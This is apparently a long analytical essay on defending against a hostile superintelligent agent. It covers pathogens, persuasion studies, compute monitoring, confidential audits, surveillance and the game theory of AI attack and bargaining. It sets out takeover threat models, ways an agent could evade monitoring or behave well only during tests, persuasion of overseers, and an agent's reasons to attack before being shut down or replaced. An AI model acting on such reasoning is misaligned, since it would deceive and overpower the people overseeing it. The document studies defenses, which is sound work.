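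Buterin suggests that better air quality could reduce disease transmission fourfold, immediately telling people they are infected could reduce it threefold, and strengthening the immune system could reduce it 1.5-fold. Multiplied together, these give an 18-fold reduction. He puts the total at perhaps 10 to 20 times and says this would stop every existing airborne disease, even measles. In a population without immunity, each person with measles infects roughly 12 to 18 others. An 18-fold reduction would bring that down to one or fewer, but a tenfold reduction would leave it between 1.2 and 1.8, and the outbreak would keep growing.

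These are Buterin's estimates, not measurements, and they assume that everyone has the protection. Suppose each of the three measures covers half of all transmission, independently of the others. The fraction that remains is then

(1/2 + 1/8) × (1/2 + 1/6) × (1/2 + 1/3) ≈ 0.35

Transmission falls only 2.9-fold instead of 18-fold, which is not quite enough to end an outbreak in which each case would otherwise infect three others. Wide coverage therefore matters more than a slightly better filter.

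Respirators, clean air and broad sequencing work best against an unknown airborne agent, but they do little about a disease that spreads through food or insects. Buterin also says that his measures wouldn't cover mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules) or mosquito-sized killer drones. He doesn't expect people to come through a biological war unharmed, but he hopes that a good chance of an attack partly failing would deter an AI that already has a lot to lose.

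### Can AI help a novice make a virus?

Defenses against disease have to work more often if AI lets more people make pathogens. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a laboratory test of whether AI helps novices do this kind of work. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks that together model the making of a virus. Of these, 77 chosen at random could use the leading AI models and the internet, and the other 76 could use only the internet. The models ran without the safety filters that companies use to block dangerous requests.

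In the AI group, 5.2 percent completed the three core tasks, compared with 6.6 percent in the internet group, a difference of one person. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant among all participants. Combining the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made novices about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical one, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have lowered their success rate or more than doubled it.

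The trial could easily have missed a real effect because so few people finished. Experts had forecast success rates of 27 percent with AI and 12 percent without it. At the actual rates, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. Both groups also rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because people learning manual skills need to see them demonstrated.

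We can learn little from this trial about a superintelligent agent. The novices often didn't know what to ask or when an answer was wrong, and such an agent wouldn't have that problem. It might also work through experienced people or automated equipment. Newer models are much more capable than those of mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be a suitable worst-case estimate. The trial does show that good written advice isn't enough to get physical work done. An agent would still have to get that work done, and observers might notice it.

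### Robots, power grids and nuclear weapons

Robots give a software attacker a way to hurt people directly. Suppose a country has a million robots, and one manufacturer sends software updates to 600,000 of them. An intruder who takes over the update system controls all 600,000. If ten manufacturers with separate systems each updated 100,000 robots, the intruder would need six break-ins to control as many. Engineers can also build in limits that no update can change, such as a motor too weak to injure anyone or a hand-operated switch that cuts the power.

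Operators usually run a power grid so that it survives the loss of any one major component, but an attacker can disable many at once. The blackout lasts longer if the attack damages equipment than if it only switches it off. When hackers cut the power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine in 2015, workers went to the substations and restored it by hand within hours. They could do this because the equipment still worked and they knew how to run it without computers.

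Broken transformers can take a long time to replace because manufacturers build the largest ones to order. Suppose an attack destroys 30 of them and factories can supply two a month. Full repair takes 15 months, or five if the country has 20 compatible spares in storage. Hospitals and water pumps need their own power in the meantime. A data center with its own generators could keep running, so the blackout might harm people more than an agent running there.

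An agent wouldn't need nuclear weapons of its own if it could get a state to fire some. It could try to do this with false information as well as by breaking into computer systems. In 1979 a training program made American warning computers show a massive Soviet attack. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly, saw no missiles, and concluded that the warning was false. Independent sensors would protect people less if one AI system summarized all their data for the officers.

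Requiring two people to approve a nuclear launch helps much less if both rely on the same display. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Whoever makes that decision also needs a way to check the information that machines provide.

### Machines that copy themselves

Drexler's early worry about tiny self-copying machines remains speculative, because nobody has built one that can live off the natural environment. If someone did, physics would limit how fast it could spread unnoticed. Robert Freitas, a nanotechnology researcher, worked out some of these limits in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators* (2000), where "ecophagy" means consuming the living world to make more machines.

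Heat is the main limit on how fast machines could convert living matter. Freitas assumes that converting each kilogram takes about 100 million joules. The dry mass of everything alive is roughly 10¹⁵ kilograms, so converting it all would take about 10²³ joules. Freitas calculates that machines working slowly enough to warm the planet by only about 4°C, which he considers close to the threshold for immediate detection, would need about 20 months. Even at that pace, they would need roughly 100 times the power that humanity uses. Finishing in a week would release heat faster than the Earth absorbs it from the Sun.

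Freitas concludes that if machines began eating everything, careful monitoring would catch them early enough to stop them. But machines that attacked only people would give off far less heat, because human bodies make up well under a thousandth of living matter. Defenders would have to search for them much as they search for a new virus, and would also need a way to destroy any they found.

Larger machines could copy themselves with more familiar technology. If robot factories built more robot factories and their number doubled every year, 1,000 would become about a million in ten years. They would need mines, roads and power stations, so people could hardly overlook them. But it would be difficult to decide when to stop them, because they would also be making everyone richer.

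### How well AI persuades people

An attacker that can't get past a defense may be able to talk someone into switching it off. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments comparing AI with human persuaders, with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a person or an AI that tried to raise that rating, and then rated their agreement again. Other participants had a neutral chat for comparison.

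| Human persuaders | Points by which they raised agreement | Further points gained by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters included four world champions, who helped choose the topics and could win £1,000. Some of them later practised against the AI that had beaten them and were still about four points behind. In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. Canvassers from a fundraising firm raised the average gift by 6.6 pence, and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

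The AI seems to be more persuasive because it says more. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write at human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Conversations with more factual claims were more persuasive, and false claims worked about as well as true ones. An institution could therefore reduce the AI's advantage by limiting its staff to short, slow exchanges with AI systems, though it would still have to check what the AI said.

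The AI's effect also faded, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people who answered again five to ten months later. That decline matters for an election far in the future, but it matters less for an attacker, who may need someone's cooperation for only an afternoon.

Changing a stranger's view of a policy is also much easier than getting an engineer to betray an employer. But an agent can approach many people. If it had a 1 percent chance of persuading each person and approached 300 independently, it would have about a 95 percent chance of persuading at least one.

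### Testing defenses against persuasion

Telling people that they are talking to an AI does almost nothing to make it less persuasive. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults talk with a chatbot that promoted a policy. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points without a label and by 13.1 with a prominent one. The label probably made little difference because nearly everyone already knew that the chatbot was an AI. When people also saw the chatbot's purpose and instructions, support rose by only 6.3 points.

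An unaligned agent would probably not publish its instructions, but a more general warning can also help. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) told people that AI can be set up to persuade and may give only one side of an issue. In two experiments with 3,208 Americans, the warnings reduced attitude change by about 48 percent. Telling people which side the AI would take made no clear difference. The study has not yet been peer-reviewed.

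Warnings have been less effective in other situations. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports that labels changed how people saw a flattering AI but did not make them less likely to follow its advice. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), which describes two studies with 2,012 participants, suggests that disclosures like those in online shopping are also too weak to protect people from an AI that is selling something. People may discount a political argument once they suspect a motive, but still enjoy praise or accept a convenient recommendation.

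Another approach is to have a second AI watch the conversation. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong et al., 2026) tested four versions of such a system on 150 people. With immediate alerts, people followed 53.7 percent of steered recommendations, down from 71.7 percent. Briefing people beforehand, or making them write a response to each alert, had no significant effect. Four fifths of the participants never marked any message as manipulative, so the alerts seem to have helped people who didn't recognize the manipulation.

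*LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 120 people in which a manipulative AI succeeded 65.4 percent of the time. When a second, weaker AI privately advised participants, the manipulative AI's success rate fell to 30.4 percent. The advice also made people somewhat less likely to accept honest help.

Even with these defenses, persuasion keeps about half its effect or more. If a warning halved the agent's chance of persuading each person from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, the agent would still have about a 78 percent chance of persuading at least one of 300 people. An organization can do better by requiring several people to approve anything dangerous and giving them separate sources of advice. Nobody knows how well any of this would work against an AI far more persuasive than today's.

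### Buterin and the authors of AI 2027

Buterin argues that the AI 2027 scenario lets only the attacker benefit from rapid progress, and disease is one example. In the scenario, an AI called Consensus-1 kills people with engineered pathogens, although medicine had cured cancer and aging by 2029. Buterin wrote on his website in July 2025 that he found it hard to believe people in that world would have no better protection against infection.

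His defenses depend on three conditions. Consensus-1 must not control all the local police and security forces, it must not be able to hack every region's defenses at once, and it must not dominate public information so completely that nobody wants to resist. To meet the third condition, he wants a less centralized media and a personal AI for everyone that is loyal to its user. Each person would then face the super-persuader with help from an analyzer that is only slightly less capable. If there isn't time to reach everyone, he would start with politicians, civil servants and the staff of key companies.

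Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, replied in comments on *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* that he sees no contradiction in its technology. In the scenario, great inventions appear in 2028 and 2029, but nearly all of them come from misaligned AIs at two huge companies that have absorbed or crushed their rivals. Nobody can have a loyal personal AI because nobody has learned to make one. The leading AIs could fund many impressive defensive projects while neglecting the few that would stop them.

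He thinks a friendly superintelligence would probably lose to a hostile one that was six months ahead. He grants that it could prepare for any particular attack and foil it, but the stronger AI could find an attack it had missed or sabotage its work. He would be more hopeful if several companies stayed within three months of one another and at least one had an aligned AI, but he doubts this will happen because making an AI safe would probably delay a company by more than three months.

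Kokotajlo also argues that survival takes more than protecting people from disease and hacking. Even if France secured its power grid, it would still have to defeat an army of robots built by the combined industries of America and China. Lukas Finnveden, another participant, suggested that governments could give different military units AI from different companies. He added that this might fail if all those AIs were misaligned and agreed to divide the world among themselves.

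Davidson thought a six-month lag mattered less, because installing defenses across a country and carrying out a takeover would both take years. To test for sabotage, he proposed that the company's staff separately ask human experts and the AI to list the 50 most promising defensive projects. If the experts listed an excellent idea that the AI had left out, that would be evidence against the AI. Kokotajlo replied that people would disagree about what the omission meant, and that executives who already trusted the AI would accept its excuses.

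Buterin is right that the scenario's attacker could have great difficulty against a well-defended population. Kokotajlo's strongest point is that the attacker's allies might build the defenses. A personal AI analyzer would then be no use, and the same could be true of a new vaccine. His objection has much less force against air filters or respirators that people installed or stored before any such AI existed. These have no software to take over and don't depend on who leads the race later, but they don't stop robots.

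## Watching for threats and enforcing limits

Air filters and respirators don't stop robots, so defenders also have to notice when somebody is building a robot army. In the surveillance step of Drexler's plan, observers work out an upper limit on what each untrusted actor could physically do. A superintelligent agent may be able to hide its goals under questioning, but it still needs computers, electricity and weapons factories, all of which outsiders can measure.

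### What outsiders can measure

A large data center is hard to hide. Satellites can photograph the building and its cooling equipment, the power company knows how much electricity it sells to the site, and chip makers know where they ship their products. Observers can also count a factory's deliveries of parts and materials to estimate the most robots it could build. The scarcest input sets the limit, so a factory with enough steel for 10,000 robots but enough motors for only 2,000 can build at most 2,000.

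Laboratories are much harder to watch. In *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, a Foresight Institute paper, Peterson, Miller and Duettmann point out that work on nuclear weapons is large enough for satellites to provide useful evidence, while a few people in a small laboratory could prepare a biological attack with ordinary equipment. They think that monitoring would have to be about as extensive as in a pervasive surveillance state to prevent this. Present methods fall well short, since the illegal drug trade still moves huge sums in secret after decades of enforcement. An unauthorized laboratory could use the same channels, though the paper suggests that legalizing drugs might shrink those channels.

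### What a power supply reveals

Suppose an untrusted company has a site with a 100-megawatt power supply, and observers want to know how many copies of a human-level AI it could run. They assume that the best chip anyone can buy does 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second and uses 2 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling and other equipment. That is 10¹² operations per joule of energy. They also borrow Karnofsky's assumption that one copy needs 10¹⁴ operations per second. If P is the power supply in watts, e the operations per joule and c the operations per second that each copy needs, the limit is

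P × e / c = 10⁸ × 10¹² / 10¹⁴ = 1,000,000 copies

The site would need 50,000 chips to reach this limit, so if the company could have bought at most 20,000, the limit falls to 400,000 copies. The least certain number is c, the computation each copy needs. If c is only a tenth of what Karnofsky supposed, the limit is ten times as high.

By the same figures, the site can do at most 10²⁰ operations per second. It would therefore need at least 58 days to train a model that took as much computation as Epoch's speculative estimate for Grok 4, and at least 16 hours to train one like Kimi K2.5. Real training runs would take longer, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data.

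A company could hide some of its electricity use by running its own generators. But nearly all the electricity a computer uses becomes heat, and 100 megawatts of heat would be difficult to conceal.

As algorithms improve, a site can run more copies of a model on the same power. If the cost of running a model of a given quality keeps falling tenfold a year, the same site could run ten million copies a year later. To keep the company to a million copies, a government would have to cut its power to 10 megawatts after one year, 1 megawatt after two, and 100 kilowatts after three. About 80 American homes use 100 kilowatts, so by then observers would have to watch ordinary office buildings.

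If everyone's algorithms improve equally, though, the site still does the same share of the world's AI work. A power limit therefore remains useful against an attack that requires outmatching everyone else, but as algorithms improve it becomes less useful against one that requires only a fixed level of ability, such as designing a pathogen. Observers would also have to allow for secret improvements. At the recent rate of progress, a company with algorithms eight months ahead would get four times as much work from each chip as observers expected.

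An agent could also spread itself across rented or stolen chips. Ten thousand computer rooms that use 10 kilowatts each need as much power as a single 100-megawatt site, but none of them would stand out. Spreading out makes training harder because the chips have to exchange large amounts of data, but copies that work separately need far less communication. So power monitoring should work better against secret training than against an agent that has already escaped and is trying to run more copies of itself.

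### Inspecting without seeing everything

To find a dispersed agent, observers would need customer records, network traffic and laboratory orders, which people have good reasons to keep private. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) describes ways to learn one fact from private data without seeing the rest. For example, a bomb-sniffing dog can show whether a bag contains explosives without revealing what else is in it.

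They identify three common obstacles. Someone who receives information can usually copy it and use it for something else. It is also hard to share one fact without revealing others. For example, a driver's license shows a doorman its owner's address as well as her age. And if an overseer sees all the information to protect everyone else's privacy, someone has to check that the overseer doesn't misuse it.

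*Security without dystopia* (Drexler, 2024) proposes using such methods to look for bioterrorism and rogue AI without mass surveillance. The tools include redaction, which removes details an inspector doesn't need; query filters, which block questions outside the agreed purpose; limits on how often anyone may ask; and permissions that people can withdraw.

*Defense-favoured coordination design sketches* outlines how an AI auditor could carry out an inspection. Suppose a regulator wants to know whether the company with the 100-megawatt site is secretly running a large group of agents. With Drexler's tools added, the inspection could go like this:

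1. The regulator and the company agree on the questions, such as whether any customer used more than 10,000 chips last month. A query filter rejects any others.
2. They choose an AI auditor and install it on a sealed computer that can send out nothing except its report.
3. The company gives the auditor its records. The auditor asks for anything that seems to be missing, and compares the recorded work with readings from the regulator's own electricity meter. If the records explain only 70 of the 100 megawatts, the company has to account for the rest.
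4. The auditor writes a report that answers the questions and says how confident it is. It redacts customers' names.
5. Both sides receive the report, and the auditor's copy of the company's data is deleted.
6. If the report describes a serious threat, three of five keyholders, perhaps including a judge and a member of the opposition, can agree to reveal the customer's name.

The rate limit matters because answers that are harmless on their own can identify someone when combined. Twenty well-chosen yes-or-no questions are enough to single out one customer among a million. Sharing the final permission among several keyholders protects against abuse. If each keyholder independently had a 10 percent chance of being corrupt, the chance that at least three were corrupt would be about 0.9 percent. That estimate holds only if the keyholders are independent. A friendly majority on the panel could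 still expose a political opponent.

As with the review of the July attack, the auditor should run on a different model from the agents it inspects. A reader of *Defense-favoured coordination design sketches* raised a similar concern about the paper's other tools, which could all favor the same side in a dispute if they were built on one model.

### What exists and what remains a proposal

Some of these methods are already in everyday use. Secret ballots let officials count votes without learning who cast each one, and encrypted messaging services deliver messages they can't read. Cryptographers also have methods that let people compute an answer from data they can't see. In 2020, Trask and colleagues wrote that these methods could in theory perform any computation, but that some were very slow and the field lacked the general-purpose software needed for widespread use. *Syft 0.5* (2021)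 describes software that combines several of them.

The US National Security Agency tried something similar before 2001. Peterson and colleagues describe Thinthread, a monitoring system that filtered data and encrypted information about individuals. It would decrypt a person's data only if a judge found probable cause to connect them with a serious crime. The agency canceled Thinthread shortly before the attacks of September 11, and officials eventually chose a similar system without these protections to replace it.

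*Defense-favoured coordination design sketches* says that AI can already help an oversight body search records it is allowed to see. The more useful versions of confidential inspection would need to be very reliable, and might also need hardware that could prove it was running the right program and keeping no data. Inspecting a site run by a superintelligent agent that wants to fool the inspectors has only been proposed.

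### What the law lets defenders do

Suppose an inspection finds a dangerous agent that owns a delivery company in one country and runs on rented chips in another. The defenders have to obey laws that the agent can ignore. In their post on offense and defense, otto.barten and Martin describe five legal forms that a defensive AI could take.

| Legal form | What it could do about the agent | What limits it |
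|---|---|---|
| Security company | Keep the agent out of its clients' systems | It has few legal powers outside its clients' servers |
| Police | Seize the company's drones and bank accounts | It can act only in its own country, after someone breaks the law |
| Army | Attack the data center abroad | The attack could start a war, and armies usually can't act against their own citizens |
| Security service | Sabotage the data center in secret | The other country could retaliate if it found out |
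| Sovereign, which runs a state or closely advises its leader | Anything the constitution allows | It might need a democratic mandate, which people may not want to give an AI |

None of these forms can simply switch the agent off. The easiest legal route may be to get an owner's consent. A data center's owner can usually cut off a customer who breaks the rental contract, and the owner of a misbehaving AI will often want it stopped. But otto.barten and Martin note that some owners might want their AI to take over, or might not believe it could. An agent that gained power through persuasion and lawful purchases would give the police no reason to act.

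Legal action also takes time. If the agent doubles its hardware every two days and a court order takes ten days, it will have 32 times as much hardware when the order arrives. A government could pass a law that requires cloud companies to suspend a suspicious account for a day while a judge reviews the evidence. If the suspension took effect within 24 hours, the agent would have at most about 1.4 times as much hardware. After a false alarm, an innocent customer would lose one day's work. The country where the chips are located would still need an equivalent law.

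Governments can prepare for this without restricting AI much today. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) argues that governments should avoid overregulation in the short term while building their capacity to regulate. Its recommendations include reporting requirements, powers to gather information, and protection for employees who report dangers. Those employees could tell a government about an AI system that monitoring electricity use would miss.

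### How much surveillance would be enough?

Limited inspections might miss an attack that needs very little equipment. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. His example is a world in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Governments could not remove those materials from every home, and many cities would be destroyed.

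Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from committing terrible crimes, and the world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems. People also have many different motives, and a few would destroy civilization even if they suffered greatly for it. Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in global GDP lasting over a decade. He considers the hypothesis an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

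To illustrate what prevention might require, Nick Bostrom's "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" describes a "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone would wear a tag with cameras and microphones, AI would analyze the recordings as they arrive, and officers would investigate anything suspicious. If this cost $140 per person per year, the whole world could be constantly monitored for less than 1 percent of global GDP.

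False alarms would be a serious problem even if the cameras worked perfectly. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would carry out such an attack, or more than 8,000 in a population of eight billion. A system that caught 8,000 attackers and wrongly flagged 0.1 percent of everyone else would flag eight million innocent people, or 1,000 for each attacker. Bostrom thinks that if a few great cities had already been destroyed, people would probably support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. Even to reach that ratio, the system would have to cut its false alarm rate to 0.01 percent.

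The tags would also miss an agent with no body, though they might catch people who helped it. To find the agent itself, observers would have to monitor activity on computers, where people now keep much of their private lives.

Bostrom argues that protection against catastrophe is one weighty reason for stronger policing and global governance, but he does not conclude that anyone should build this system. He says such surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, and that a world government captured by a bad ideology might permanently end political progress. The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, is skeptical that the world is becoming more vulnerable in this way, and warns against relying too heavily on governance.

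Whether superintelligent agents make the world vulnerable in Bostrom's sense depends on the smallest attack that would succeed. If takeover needs robot factories and large data centers, defenders can watch those and leave most people alone. If an agent can kill nearly everyone with a small laboratory, watching only large facilities won't be enough unless other defenses, such as clean air and respirators, stop the attack.

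### Who would control the defenses?

A system that can stop any attacker could also help its operators seize power. Coup leaders have usually needed many soldiers and officials to cooperate, but AI systems could do those people's work instead. A president could order the defensive AIs to obey him alone, or an AI company could secretly train them to obey its chief executive. A few officials could also keep the most capable systems for themselves. More effective defenses would make it harder for anyone else to stop the people controlling them.

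Governments are likely to want this control. In *Locked Down*, Leicht argues that states have stayed in charge through earlier technological revolutions by taking over powerful technologies such as tanks, missiles and supercomputers. A reader of *AI-enabled coups*, a post about how a small group could use AI to seize power, raises the cynical possibility, without predicting it, that leaders who fear a coup might put their own allies in charge of AI laboratories so that any coup would come from their side. A measure against coups could therefore make one easier.

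Peterson and colleagues want to avoid a central authority. They think top-down surveillance tends to lead to abuse, and that having citizens also watch the watchers could limit abuse but would destroy privacy. They prefer a decentralized network of automatic monitors that reveal information to people only when it meets criteria everyone agreed on beforehand. The monitors would also watch one another and act against any that malfunctioned.

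This network would be a version of Drexler's active shield. Engineers would design it in the open, and every country would switch it on at the same time, so nobody would have to trust a single institution. Peterson and colleagues also want AI systems with many different owners and goals to check one another, so that people don't have to hope one system is benevolent. They say all of this depends on much more secure software, because an attacker who took over the monitors would control the shield.

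A central service can combine reports from different countries, fix a flaw everywhere at once, and act without waiting for a vote. But one corrupt leader or hidden flaw could turn the whole service against the public. A decentralized network is harder to capture, but it might fail to connect the warning signs in time. It is also less decentralized than it looks if every monitor runs the same AI model.

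Peterson and colleagues acknowledge another problem: getting to the point where everyone can switch the network on. Once the designs exist, one side might finish building first and attack before the others are ready. Each side knows this, so each has a reason to strike early even if none wants a war. Peterson and colleagues see no simple answer. The completed network would also have what they call an effective monopoly of force. In Bostrom's terms it would be a singleton, though one without a single ruler.

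### Can a security service be impartial?

A security service can apply a rule impartially. Suppose the rule says that anyone with more than 5,000 drones must accept an inspection. Overseers could give the service's AI the same case twice, with the two countries' names swapped, and see whether its decision changed. If it treated the countries differently in 1 percent of cases, testing 500 such pairs would have about a 99 percent chance of revealing at least one difference. A very capable system might recognize the tests and behave well only during them, so overseers would also have to check its real decisions.

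No rule affects everyone equally. A limit of 5,000 drones constrains a large delivery company but not a small one, and a ban on new weapons favors countries that already have old ones. Somebody has to choose the rules, and AI can't make that choice neutral. People are more likely to accept a service that enforces a few physical limits than one that settles disputes over land or religion. They are also more likely to accept it if they can change the rules later without first defeating the service.

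The public could use structured transparency to watch the service in turn. *Defense-favoured coordination design sketches* proposes that AI routinely compare institutions' public claims with their internal records. Its example is the British Post Office, whose faulty computer system led to hundreds of wrongful prosecutions that earlier checks could have prevented. *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (2023) adds that structured transparency lets small actors audit information they can't see themselves. For example, a town council with no access to its residents' records could still learn whether the service had searched them without a judge's approval. Someone would still need the power to act on the answer. The design sketches also warn that tools for confidential cooperation could help people plot a coup.

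### Does wide distribution make this easier?

If many countries and companies have powerful AI, they can resist a security service that turns against them, but the service also has more actors to watch. Suppose each operator of powerful AI has a 1 percent chance per year of losing control of a dangerous agent. The chance that at least one operator does so in a given year is about 10 percent with ten operators and nearly 100 percent with 1,000.

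But each agent would be weaker. If the operators share the world's AI hardware equally, an agent that captures one of 1,000 operators would need a lead of about 40 months, at the recent rate of progress, to match all the others combined. An agent that captures one of ten would need about 13 months. Wide distribution therefore protects against attacks that require a large share of the world's resources, but it increases the risk from attacks that require very little.

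This suggests spreading general AI ability widely while restricting the few tools that make small attacks deadly. In Bostrom's example, a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so people would not need their own synthesis machines. Biologists could still get DNA, and inspectors would watch a few dozen companies instead of every laboratory in the world. This works only while the dangerous tools are scarce and hard to make. If an agent found an attack that needed only things as common as glass, metal and a battery, inspectors would have no short list of suppliers to watch.

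## When agents and states would prefer peace to a gamble

Even a failed attack can kill many people, so people in a prepared world are safer if capable agents choose not to attack. That choice depends on what an agent could win, what it already has, and whether it expects to keep what it has.

### When an agent would attack

Suppose an agent values victory at 1, defeat at 0, and peaceful coexistence with people at c, which is somewhere in between. If its chance of winning is p, an attack is worth p to it, so it attacks when

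p > c

An agent that values coexistence half as much as victory attacks only if it thinks it has a better than even chance.

Defenders can lower p with interceptors, repaired software and inspections, and raise c by giving the agent a secure share of the future. If better defenses cut an agent's chance of winning from 30 to 5 percent, it prefers peace as long as c is above 0.05. The damage from fighting also discourages attack. If a war would destroy a fifth of what the agent hopes to win, victory is worth 0.8, and an agent with c at 0.05 prefers to attack only if its chance of winning is above 6.25 percent.

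How much people must offer depends on the agent's goals. An agent that only wants to run a delivery business might be almost fully satisfied with a tiny share of the world's resources. For an agent that wants as many digits of pi as possible and values each digit equally, 1 percent of the resources is worth only 1 percent as much as all of them (c = 0.01). It would rather take a 2 percent chance of getting everything than keep that 1 percent for certain. Against such an agent, people would need nearly perfect defenses or would have to give up a very large share.

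The agent acts on its own estimate of p, which may be wrong. Secret defenses don't deter anyone, so people have a reason to reveal some of their defenses, although this also helps an attacker plan around them.

### Promises that are hard to keep

Suppose an agent has a 40 percent chance of winning a war against people this year, and the war would destroy a fifth of the world's resources. Attacking would give the agent an expected 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 of the original resources and leave people with 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. Both would do better by agreeing that the agent gets 0.4 and people get 0.6. However, the value of coexistence to the agent also depends on how people will treat it later.

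But people are also installing defenses that will cut the agent's chance of success to 5 percent next year. Attacking will then be worth only 0.04 to it, so people could reduce its share to 0.05 and it would still prefer peace. If the agent expects this, it attacks now, even if people intend to keep their promise.

The political scientist James Fearon analyzed this commitment problem in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Two states may both prefer a peaceful bargain and still fight, because the one growing stronger can't guarantee that it won't demand more later.

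An agent has even less to lose if it expects its developer to switch it off soon and replace it with a model that has different goals. In that case c is close to zero, and a 3 percent chance of winning may look attractive. Threatening to punish the agent doesn't help, because it already expects an outcome as bad as the punishment.

People face the same temptation when the agent is the one growing stronger. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, call this a "Thucydides Trap", after the ancient historian who blamed the Peloponnesian War on Sparta's fear of a rising Athens. If people expect an AI to become too powerful to stop, they have a reason to destroy it early, whatever they have promised, and the AI can foresee this.

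So if people build defenses slowly and visibly, any agent that can already attack has a reason to do so before the defenses are finished. People avoid this problem if they finish the defenses before such an agent exists. If they are late, they could install the defenses quickly, or give the agent part of its share at once, for example as computing time, which they can't take back once the agent has used it.

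### Property and contracts for AI

Salib, a legal scholar, and Goldstein, a philosopher, propose using the law to make peace worth more to unaligned AIs. They start with a game in which people and AIs each choose whether to attack the other. Switching an AI off, retraining it or taking total control of it counts as an attack by people.

| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
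| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI gets 5,000, people get 0 |
| AI leaves people alone | AI gets 0, people get 5,000 | 3,000 each |

These payoffs create a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gets more by attacking, whatever the other side does. An attacker gets 5,000 instead of 3,000 if the other side stays peaceful, and 1,000 instead of nothing if the other side attacks. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they would have gotten 3,000 each by staying at peace.

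Salib and Goldstein think present law creates this situation. An AI is its owner's property, and a company has little use for an AI that shares 40 percent of the company's goals if it can replace it with one that shares 80 percent. The company benefits from switching off the old system, while the risk of retaliation falls on everyone. If the AI resists, the police and perhaps the army will take the company's side, so the AI has a reason to disempower all of them.

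The game also assumes that attack has the advantage over defense, which a prepared world would try to change. Suppose a surprise attack earned only 2,500 and left the victim with 1,500. Each side would then do better not to attack, whatever the other did. But the AI would also need protection, or people could still gain by switching it off.

A right not to be deleted may not reliably give AIs that protection. In one version of the game, people obey such a law but make the AI work mostly for them, so that they get 3,500 and the AI gets 1,500. The AI prefers this to a war worth 1,000, and people prefer it to leaving the AI alone. But if a surprise attack earned 3,999 instead of 5,000, there would be only 3,999 to divide, too little to give the AI more than 1,000 and people more than 3,000, as each would require. Every unit the AI receives comes out of people's share, so it has good reason to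 doubt that they will respect the right for long.

Trade can make both sides richer. An AI might design a vaccine in exchange for computing time to use as it likes. Salib and Goldstein would let AIs make contracts, own property and sue people who damage it, as corporations can. Courts can enforce small contracts, and a long series of those could be worth more than a war. In Salib and Goldstein's example, each side gains 3 from every trade, so after 1,667 trades it has more than the 5,000 it could have gained from a surprise attack. They wouldn't rely on a mutual promise not to attack, because a successful attack might leave no court to enforce it.

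This calculation assumes that a trade in the distant future is worth as much as one today. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting the future would generally just increase the number of trades needed, but that is true only if the discount is very small. If an agent values each trade 0.1 percent less than the one before, all its future trades together are worth 3 / 0.001 = 3,000, so no number of trades would make it prefer peace. The discount would have to be below 0.06 percent per trade for that to happen. The same is true of an agent that faces a 0.1 percent chance of replacement after each trade, so contract rights can't secure peace with an agent that expects its developer to replace it soon.

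Trade also doesn't remove the fear of a first strike. An AI that expects people to attack gets a payoff of 1,000 by attacking and zero by trading. So contract rights give each side a reason to stay peaceful if it trusts the other, but the two sides still have to build that trust. A long record of honored contracts might help them do so.

Some evidence suggests that trade reduces violence between people. Salib and Goldstein cite a review in which about twice as many studies linked trade with peace as linked it with conflict. They also cite an experiment in which Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. But this evidence comes from people who had similar abilities and needed one another.

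### If the agent doesn't need people

A much stronger agent has less reason to keep a bargain. Salib and Goldstein limit their argument mainly to AIs of roughly human ability, with a wide margin on either side. They accept that an AI that could reliably overpower humanity might need nothing from people and risk nothing by attacking them.

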